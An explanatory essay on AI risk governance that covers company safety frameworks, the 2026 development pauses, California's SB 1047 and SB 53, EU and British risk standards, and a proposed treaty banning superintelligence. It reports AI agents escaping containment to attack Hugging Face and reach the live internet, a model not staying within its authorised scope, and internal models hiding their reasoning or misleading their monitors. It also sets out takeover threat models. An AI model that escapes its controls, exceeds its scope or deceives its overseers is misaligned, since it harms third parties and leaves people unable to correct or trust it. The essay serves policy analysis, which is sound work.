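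1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.23

or about 23%. Critics could then dispute the 5%, which they can't do with a word like "acceptable".

### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, compared the twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas. They scored each criterion 0% if a framework didn't mention the subject, 50% for moderate detail with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Frameworks scored lower for writing "we may consider" than "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three areas and another for the fourth, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

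| Framework | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Median of the twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Cohere, the lowest | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little, because scores on each criterion move in steps of 10 to 25 points. In the last row, a company that copied the best existing rule on every subject would score 51%, almost three times the median, so most frameworks are weaker than the industry has shown to be possible. Risk analysis is the exception, because even the best rules on it score badly. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which supports Collman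 and colleagues' main complaint.

The scores measure what companies have written down, which may be more or less careful than what they do. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed to share its evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a report on them. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's rules, which still contained the promise to pause.

### The stops of 2026

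Companies did stop some of their work in 2026. The table is based on their own announcements and on reports by Axios and Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal for the last entry.

| What stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| In August, OpenAI paused internal work on its new model Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | It couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking |
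| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic halted external hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments | Its own models' attacks on real organisations |
| In September, OpenAI stopped all other tool-using work with its most capable models | An agent in training had reached the live internet |
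| OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |

Anthropic has also kept a model called Model 2 unreleased. A company can hold a model back for many reasons, so this alone doesn't show that a safety rule was the cause.

The first stop came closest to applying the rules. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level in hacking, and two days later it began releasing the model but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group. This may have been consistent with the framework, because OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt and also decides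 whether a model meets it. The rule could therefore delay development but not set the length of the delay. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules.

The pauses after the two escapes went beyond what the 2025 framework required. Its thresholds depend on what a model can do, whereas the escapes were failures in how OpenAI ran its tests and training. The framework commits OpenAI to checking the evidence and reviewing its safeguards if they aren't working as expected, but not to stopping.

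OpenAI also seems to have used its judgement when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its framework lists reliable obedience to instructions as one of several grounds for considering a model safe to release. The company could probably have argued for a release under its own rules by relying on another ground, such as close monitoring.

Anthropic's pause is the clearest case because it came six months after the company dropped its promise to pause. It was also much narrower than the pause Anthropic had promised in 2023, which would have stopped the company from building more capable models.

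So judgement seems to have produced most of these stops, and it worked in situations that the rules didn't foresee. But judgement is also less dependable than a rule. In June, OpenAI staff judged that they didn't need to stop the tests that later led to the Hugging Face attack. Three of the five stops in the table came after models had got out, which would have been too late if the harm had been irreversible.

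### Why lawyers prefer vague promises

A company's lawyers have good reason to prefer "sufficiently minimize" to a number. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities can act against companies that make deceptive claims about their products, and a published safety promise may count as such a claim. The more specific the promise, the easier it is to prove that the company broke it. If a company advertises that experts failed to get past its filters in 200 hours, a single memo showing that they succeeded in 50 could be enough to prove the claim false. A promise to reduce risk "sufficiently" is much harder to test, and courts often treat vague boasts as opinions that no reasonable customer would rely on.

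Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose companies to legal claims, but regard this as the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. Companies can avoid that accountability by being less specific. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. This doesn't prove why xAI removed the thresholds, but outsiders could have used them to check whether the company was following its own rules.

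California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. That amount is tiny for a company like Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in a single funding round. Promising less is the cheapest way for a company to avoid the fine, because the fine depends on what the company has promised.

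## Laws that ask for assurance, care or acceptable risk

A law in force is harder to loosen than a safety framework, which a company can change whenever it chooses, so most of the bargaining over a law's wording happens before it passes. In 2024 California's legislators spent months on Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener had introduced to guard against catastrophes involving the largest AI models. Successive versions would have required developers first to exclude danger, then to give assurance, and finally to take care, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

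### From excluding danger to taking care

SB 1047 covered harms such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the early versions, a model had a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to cause such a harm and doing so would be significantly more difficult without it.

The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes other people might make to the model later.

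A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. But the developer needed security against theft, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" either that the model would have no hazardous capability or that the safeguards would be "sufficient to prevent critical harms".

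Later in April, the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. By 5 June it had also changed the test for the exemption, so that a developer had to provide reasonable assurance that the model lacked a hazardous capability. It added a definition under which reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The protocol's safeguards now had to prevent only an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, instead of the harm itself.

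The final bill, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August, had no exemption. It required every developer of a covered model to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it prohibited developers from releasing one that did.

Suppose outside experts remove a model's safeguards and spend three months trying to get it to produce a complete plan for making a known pathogen. They fail, but the model solves several of the harder steps for them.

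| Version | What the developer would have to show | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | It can reasonably exclude that the model has, or may come close to, a hazardous capability | It probably can't, so it needs a protocol with safeguards sufficient to prevent the harm |
| 5 June | There is reasonable assurance that the model has no hazardous capability and won't come close to one | It probably can't, so it needs safeguards that prevent an unreasonable risk of the harm |
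| Late August | It took reasonable care, and no unreasonable risk remains | It can release the model if its tests and safeguards were careful enough and the remaining risk is reasonable |

Assurance is a claim about the model, while care is a claim about the developer's conduct. If the model later helped somebody cause a disaster, a court applying the final bill would have examined that conduct. The bill listed four relevant considerations: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. A developer could have done well on all four and still had its model help cause a disaster. It could also have done well on the comparison because its competitors were careless.

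The final bill did address residual risk. It would have required each developer to assess, in an annual statement to the state's attorney general, the risk that following its own protocol would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### The argument about guarantees

Opponents often said the bill demanded the impossible. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a group of organisations and individuals wrote that the exemption would require developers to "guarantee", even before training a model, that nobody could misuse it. They considered this unreasonable for a general-purpose technology, because developers cannot control what people do with their models.

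The exemption in California's AI safety bill didn't require a guarantee of safety, and a developer that couldn't qualify for it had another way to comply. The bill's opponents were right that nobody could give such a guarantee. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agrees with opponents at Caltech that certainty about every possible use would be "virtually impossible", but points out that the bill expressly did not require it.

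Some critics also claimed that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse, because they would have to certify some documents under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, answered that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest but wrong prediction about a model would not count. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) describes the bill's duties as testing for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and taking reasonable steps to mitigate that ability.

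The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better objection: the bill ruled out some meanings of "reasonable assurance" without defining it. A developer that was 90% confident in its safeguards and one that was 99.9% confident could both have claimed to meet the standard, although the first would have had 100 times as much doubt. Auditors and US nuclear regulators have long used the phrase to mean high confidence short of certainty, but they have established procedures for reaching that confidence, which AI developers lacked.

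The bill's supporters partly accepted the point. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that "reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care" because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. Reasonable care is also the most common standard in existing negligence law. Brookings thought the change probably meant less rigorous safety work but more certainty about what the law required.

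Another amendment probably weakened the bill more. Earlier versions would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before they caused any harm. After a request from Anthropic, the legislature limited such lawsuits to cases in which harm had occurred or was imminent. The bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is $10 million, or 2% of the damage a cyberattack had to cause to count as critical harm. The attorney general could also have sought damages, but a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets.

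### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether people would use a model in high-risk settings or for important decisions. He did not object to the wording on assurance or care.

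A law that covers only some of the dangerous models can't guarantee safety from all of them. That is a reason to extend the law to other models rather than exempt the largest ones. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener that concentrates on the largest developers. His earlier complaint about coverage also applies to SB 53, but the new law is less likely to give a false sense of security because it offers much less assurance.

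### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as its stricter version. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, a report on their assessment of its catastrophic risks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), they must also send the state, normally every three months, an assessment of the risks from using their models inside the company.

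According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

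SB 53 sets no level of risk at which a developer has to stop. If a company honestly reported a 5% chance that its new model would cause such an incident, the law would not forbid the release unless the company's own framework did.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents. These include loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says a late amendment narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack would not have counted as a reportable loss of control. It would have counted under the rule on deception only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a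 way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

A further rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for something similar in a 2024 letter about SB 1047. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes the letter, in which he called it a major improvement that companies would have to adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it. These requirements survived better than the rest of SB 1047.

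The rule doesn't make a company's risk estimate reliable. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic rated one of its risks "very low" in February 2026 without knowing that its biological filters were missing from some of its platforms. If that mistake was honest and reasonable, the exemption would protect the company.

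Such a rule can also discourage companies from discussing danger at all, as a reader objected in a comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, because a company that says nothing about a risk can't make a false statement about it. The required reports limit this problem, since a large developer can't stay completely silent, but it can still be vague. Andreessen Horowitz had feared the opposite under SB 1047, that lawyers would tell developers to list every conceivable risk until the lists were no longer informative. A company could easily produce a report that is both vague and overlong by listing every risk without estimating any of them.

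### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and instead follows SB 53 in requiring published frameworks and incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. California had also considered such a ban before settling for disclosure.

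### "Acceptable" risk in European law

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does set a condition on the risk itself for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. Developers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and add safeguards against those they can't eliminate. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable".

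Article 9 gives no number for how much risk can be judged acceptable. For most of these systems the developer makes that judgement itself, though regulators can challenge it later. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

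General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, a company describes levels of risk in advance, mostly by what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It then assesses each model, leaves a safety margin, and doesn't go ahead if the risk is unacceptable.

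OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to comply with both the European code and SB 53. The document exists alongside the company's older voluntary framework and has three tiers for each of three dangers. In biology, for example, a Tier 2 model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and a Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

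Suppose a new model reaches Tier 2 in biology. OpenAI tests the safeguards and considers how likely and how large the remaining harm is. As under its older framework, OpenAI doesn't release the model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If it accepts the remaining risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

That record is better than a bare statement that a model is safe, because the company has to write down the assumptions behind its claim. OpenAI also treats the abilities it finds in one-off tests as a minimum, since people may later get more out of the model. It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

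But this framework, like the older one, doesn't put a number on the risk OpenAI will accept. An outsider can therefore check whether OpenAI followed the procedure, but not whether it reached the right answer. OpenAI has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, which it thinks companies can deal with better through monitoring after release. It describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

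### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law has a much older standard for how much risk is acceptable. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers speak of making a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained the idea in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and may leave the risk in place only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

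Suppose a machine has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of killing its operator. A guard that lasts 20 years would lower this to 1 in 50,000. On average, the guard prevents

20 × (1/5,000 − 1/50,000) = 0.0036 deaths

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the guard is worth £7,200. The employer clearly must fit it if it costs £5,000, and probably also if it costs £15,000, because a cost of about twice the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. The employer could refuse if it cost £500,000.

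ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") sets no fixed level of acceptable risk, so a risk that was acceptable last year may become unacceptable when somebody invents a cheaper guard. The employer has to show why doing more would be unreasonable. A rule like this could suit AI safeguards, many of which are cheap compared with the revenue from a model.

But ALARP alone would permit an extremely dangerous activity if every further precaution were expensive enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) therefore adds upper limits on risk, set out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). These limits guide the regulator's decisions but are not in the statute.

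| Risk | HSE's figure for one year |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker, upper limit | 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of a member of the public, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of either, low enough that HSE usually asks for nothing more | 1 in 1 million |
| One accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more people, upper limit | 1 in 5,000 |

The limits for individuals would be a poor guide to catastrophes. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everybody would put each person's risk exactly at the limit for the public. HSE has a separate figure for large accidents because many deaths at once are worse for a society than the same number spread over many small accidents.

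That figure is also the closest to the new AI laws, because it concerns an accident of almost the same size. California's legislators and OpenAI both set their threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 victims, but neither said how often such an accident would be tolerable.

### Why frontier AI has no such number

Operators of chemical plants know how often valves leak, pumps stop and alarms fail, and they combine these rates to estimate the chance of a large accident, even one that has never happened at their own plant. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a language model. The chance of misuse also depends on how many people try and how skilled they are, and language models, unlike plant designs, change every few months.

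Some experts have proposed a numerical limit anyway. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants AI companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of their systems is no more than one in 100 million, which he compares with the standard for nuclear reactors. The figure is reasonable for a harm that could kill everyone. But by the rule of three, companies would need 300 million years without a loss of control to show this from their record alone, so the evidence would have to come from understanding how the systems work.

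Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung made a more cautious proposal in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Companies would choose an acceptable level of risk and use it to decide which AI abilities should trigger safeguards. They would still base decisions about particular models mainly on those abilities, because estimates of risk are too unreliable. The researchers think regulators should eventually set that level, since a company shouldn't decide alone how much danger to impose on the public.

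Setting a numerical limit is also politically difficult. A government that allowed a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of a disaster would be publicly accepting that chance. HSE could do this for industrial sites because people already knew them and many depended on them for work. Governments can avoid the argument by writing "acceptable" or "unreasonable" into law instead, but somebody still accepts a level of risk each time a company releases a model.

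### Duties of process and duties of outcome

A law can impose a duty of process, which requires a company to do certain things, such as testing a model and publishing the results. It can also impose a duty of outcome, which requires that the risk stays below some level or that a harm doesn't occur. Most of these laws contain many more duties of process than duties of outcome.

| Law or agreement | Main duties of process | Limit on the risk |
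|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Protocol, tests, yearly outside audit | No release at "unreasonable" risk |
| SB 53 | Framework, risk assessments, incident reports | None |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Framework, incident reports | None |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Continuous risk management | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" |
| European code for general-purpose models | Risk tiers and a recorded decision | Whatever the company has defined as acceptable |
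| British safety law | Assessment of risks | As low as reasonably practicable, with HSE's figures as guidelines |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | None reported |

The White House accord is the weakest of these. President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". An outside auditor could still be useful if the companies let it see enough and publish what it finds.

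Duties to follow a process, such as publishing a report, are easier to enforce because a regulator can check compliance without knowing how dangerous the company's model is. They also give outsiders information that only the company would otherwise have. But a company can fulfil all of these duties and still cause a disaster without breaking any rule.

A duty of outcome targets the harm itself, but somebody has to decide whether the company has met it. Under SB 1047, the developer would have decided before the release, and a court might have reviewed that decision once harm occurred or was imminent. If the harm is irreversible, a ruling after it occurs comes too late. The threat of a lawsuit might make a developer more careful, but it can't correct an honest mistake.

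Under a licensing system, a regulator would decide whether a developer could release a model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended licensing to the US Senate in 2023, as Wiener pointed out in August 2024. Wiener left it out of his bill because he considered it too invasive so early in the technology's development. A licensing agency would find the risk as hard to estimate as a developer does, but it would have no commercial interest in the release.

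## A ban on building superintelligence

None of these laws forbids building superintelligence. Some researchers want governments to ban it because they think nobody could control such a system and that not building one is the only way to prevent a takeover. If nobody builds a superintelligence, none can take over. But a ban doesn't ensure that nobody builds one, so its value as a guarantee depends on how many violations governments could detect and stop.

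### Why MIRI thinks nothing weaker would work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made the most detailed case for a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the argument and a complete draft treaty.

The argument for a ban starts from how developers make AI models. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the model performs well. Nobody can edit those numbers to give the model a chosen goal or read from them how it will act in a new situation. Models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite efforts to stop them, and controlling a system much cleverer than its makers should be harder than fixing those problems. Engineers usually learn from failures, but people might not survive a failure to control such a system.

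Scher and colleagues then reject the alternatives:

- A licensing agency wouldn't know how to control a superintelligence any better than the companies do.
- Better defences would come too late against some new weapons, and might never work against others.
- Early AI systems could do the safety research, but people would first have to trust those systems or find a way to get honest work out of untrustworthy ones.
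- If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction would justify a ban on building it. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

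The most disputed premise is that developers won't learn to control superintelligence before they build it. Scher and colleagues say they don't fully defend it. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000, or expects safety research to catch up, could accept the rest of the argument and still prefer regulation to a ban.

### Conditions for lifting a ban

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute. Bloomberg reported it on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Its signatories want to prohibit building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

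They included Stuart Russell, who has proposed a limit of one in 100 million on the yearly risk of losing control. Hardin (2026) quotes him in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description is fair if developers can eventually meet the conditions, but the prohibition would be permanent if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can control a superintelligence.

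Max Tegmark, the institute's president, has also suggested a variant that would apply earlier, making AGI illegal unless its developer could give quantitative safety bounds. In *Provably Safe AI*, he compares this to the US rule that nobody may sell a drug without figures for its side effects.

Drug companies get those figures by giving the drug to volunteers, and a trial can often continue after one of them falls ill. Nobody can measure the risk of AI takeover this way, because a trial could not continue after a takeover. The bound would have to come from a proof or a well-tested theory, and neither exists for a general AI system, so for now Tegmark's rule would amount to a ban. The rule would also need to set a maximum risk, because otherwise a developer could satisfy it by proving that the risk of takeover was no more than 30%.

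### How the draft agreement would work

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. The main rule would limit the total number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. Training with more than 10^24 calculations would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only training methods from an approved list. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10^23.

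These limits are strict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 calculations to train, five times the maximum. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Computation is easier to control because large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) into facilities open to inspection. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

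The table shows how long a hidden group of chips would take to reach the 10^24 limit and how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find the chips.

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach the limit | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | High, because of the building's size and power use |
| 10,000 | About a day | Probably high |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
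| 100 | 4 months | Perhaps low |
| 16 | 2 years | Low |

The groups of chips that are hardest to find are also the slowest, so the limit on chips and the limit on training work well together. A hidden group of 100 chips could still break the rules within months. It would not produce a superintelligence with 2025 methods, since developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times as many calculations, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

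Countries would also ban research into better training methods, more efficient chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum.

| Measure | What it would probably detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | A declared training run that is too large or uses a forbidden method | A more capable model trained within the limits |
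| Chip tracking | Large data centres and new chips that disappear after leaving the factory | Small groups of chips, and some of the 100,000 to 1 million H100s probably already smuggled into China |
| Monitoring of chip use | Large-scale training at a declared site | An existing model doing forbidden research |
| Research ban | A secret project with many staff | A few people trying a new approach on ordinary computers |
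| Surprise inspections | Forbidden work at a site somebody already suspects | A site nobody suspects, or one that a leading country protects |

The last gap comes from the voting rules. An inspection would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which Scher and colleagues expect both countries to use anyway.

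The gap in monitoring chip use has probably grown since they wrote the draft. They consider it much easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than to tell what an existing one is working on. This seemed tolerable in August 2025 because existing models were not clearly able to speed up AI research very much. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had created an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Under the draft, people could keep using models trained before the ban, and nobody could withdraw the open-weight ones.

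If a country broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iraqi weapons sites in 1998 and Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 as precedents. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so the threat is least credible against the two countries most able to build a superintelligence.

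### Two arms-control regimes

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows how a ban can fail without inspections. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but created no inspectorate to check. The Soviet Union helped create the treaty, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty gave other governments no right to send inspectors. Russia did not admit that the programme had existed until 1992.

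The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, to check that countries don't turn civilian material into weapons. The official aim of these safeguards is "timely detection" of any diversion, and to deter countries from trying by the risk of early detection. For separated plutonium, inspectors aim to notice the loss of about 8 kg, roughly enough for a bomb, within a month. The agency can't stop a government that is determined to build a weapon, so it tries to give other governments time to respond.

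Scher and colleagues took many of their ideas from the IAEA, and inspections would make a secret programme on the Soviet scale much harder to hide. "Timely" detection can be defined for plutonium because engineers know roughly how long it takes to make a bomb, but nobody knows how long a country that expelled its inspectors would need to build a superintelligence. The draft would let countries keep their chips, which shortens that time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen it to a decade or more, but they judged that doing so would deprive the world of too much useful AI.

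The world can also survive fewer failures of a superintelligence ban than of nuclear non-proliferation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the IAEA's inspections support, probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence "even once", and by that standard a ban with the same record would have failed.

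They don't claim their treaty would meet that standard. The draft's preamble promises only to "reduce the chance of human extinction", and they say it is hard to predict how well enforcement would work.

### Small risks over fifty years

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody builds a superintelligence that takes over, and a ban cuts this to 0.5%. Both figures are invented. If the years are independent, the risk accumulates as the table shows.

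| Yearly risk | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no ban) | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 0.5% (ban) | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 0.5% at first, doubling every 10 years (weakening ban) | 5% | 14% | 80% |

A ban that removes nine-tenths of the yearly risk would be a large improvement, but it would still leave more than a one in five chance of takeover over 50 years. Keeping the 50-year risk below 1% would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 5,000.

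The ban might not have to last that long. Scher and colleagues want to use the time to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and would consider lifting the ban after years of successful research. Without that research, a ban would mostly postpone the danger. If the ban lasted 20 years, the risk during it would be about 10%, and the risk afterwards would depend on whether the researchers were right that superintelligence could be built safely.

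The last row shows that if a ban became harder to enforce and its yearly risk doubled every ten years, most of the benefit would be gone after 50 years.

### Objections and replies

The most serious technical objection is that training needs less and less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. Ten years at that rate would reduce it about 59,000-fold, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. They would therefore ban research as well as large training runs. If the ban slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.2 a year (another invented figure), the ten-year reduction would be only about sixfold.

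The treaty's technical body could respond by lowering the limits, but inspectors would then have to find smaller groups of chips. A single discovery could also weaken the limits as much as years of ordinary progress would. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the number of calculations needed about sevenfold.

A ban would also deprive people of the benefits of more capable AI. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, such as models for drug discovery. This would preserve many benefits, but not those of new general-purpose models. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, that he had developed with an unreleased version of Claude. Developers almost certainly couldn't train such a model within the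 proposed limits. People who think a takeover is very unlikely will think the ban gives up too much.

Critics also fear that a ban would concentrate power. Two governments would have a veto over the world's AI development, and officials everywhere would gain powers to watch researchers and control computers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think building superintelligence is more dangerous in this respect too. If somebody did manage to control a superintelligence, they argue, between one and ten people might end up with unrivalled power. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less persuasive to others because the surveillance would begin immediately.

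In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Scher and colleagues agree that an American pause alone would achieve little. They propose that both countries stop and check on each other, which Bessent's remark doesn't cover. They concede that neither government is willing to do this yet, and suggest that the two governments start with smaller steps, such as notifying each other of large training runs.

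### The debate in late 2026

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were increasingly worried about the companies' unreleased models. Some fear that the most advanced models may never be safe enough for the public, and some want to permanently stop training more intelligent models, according to the Romanian news site HotNews. Others think researchers can solve the problems.

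The staff gave two main reasons. The first is that training rewards models for success, so a more capable model can also become better at cheating. The second is that some internal models have hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one researcher as saying that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

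Axios spoke to more than two dozen people, but they were anonymous, and outsiders can't examine the models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed the main concern in its reported reply. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was only for internal research, which supports that point.

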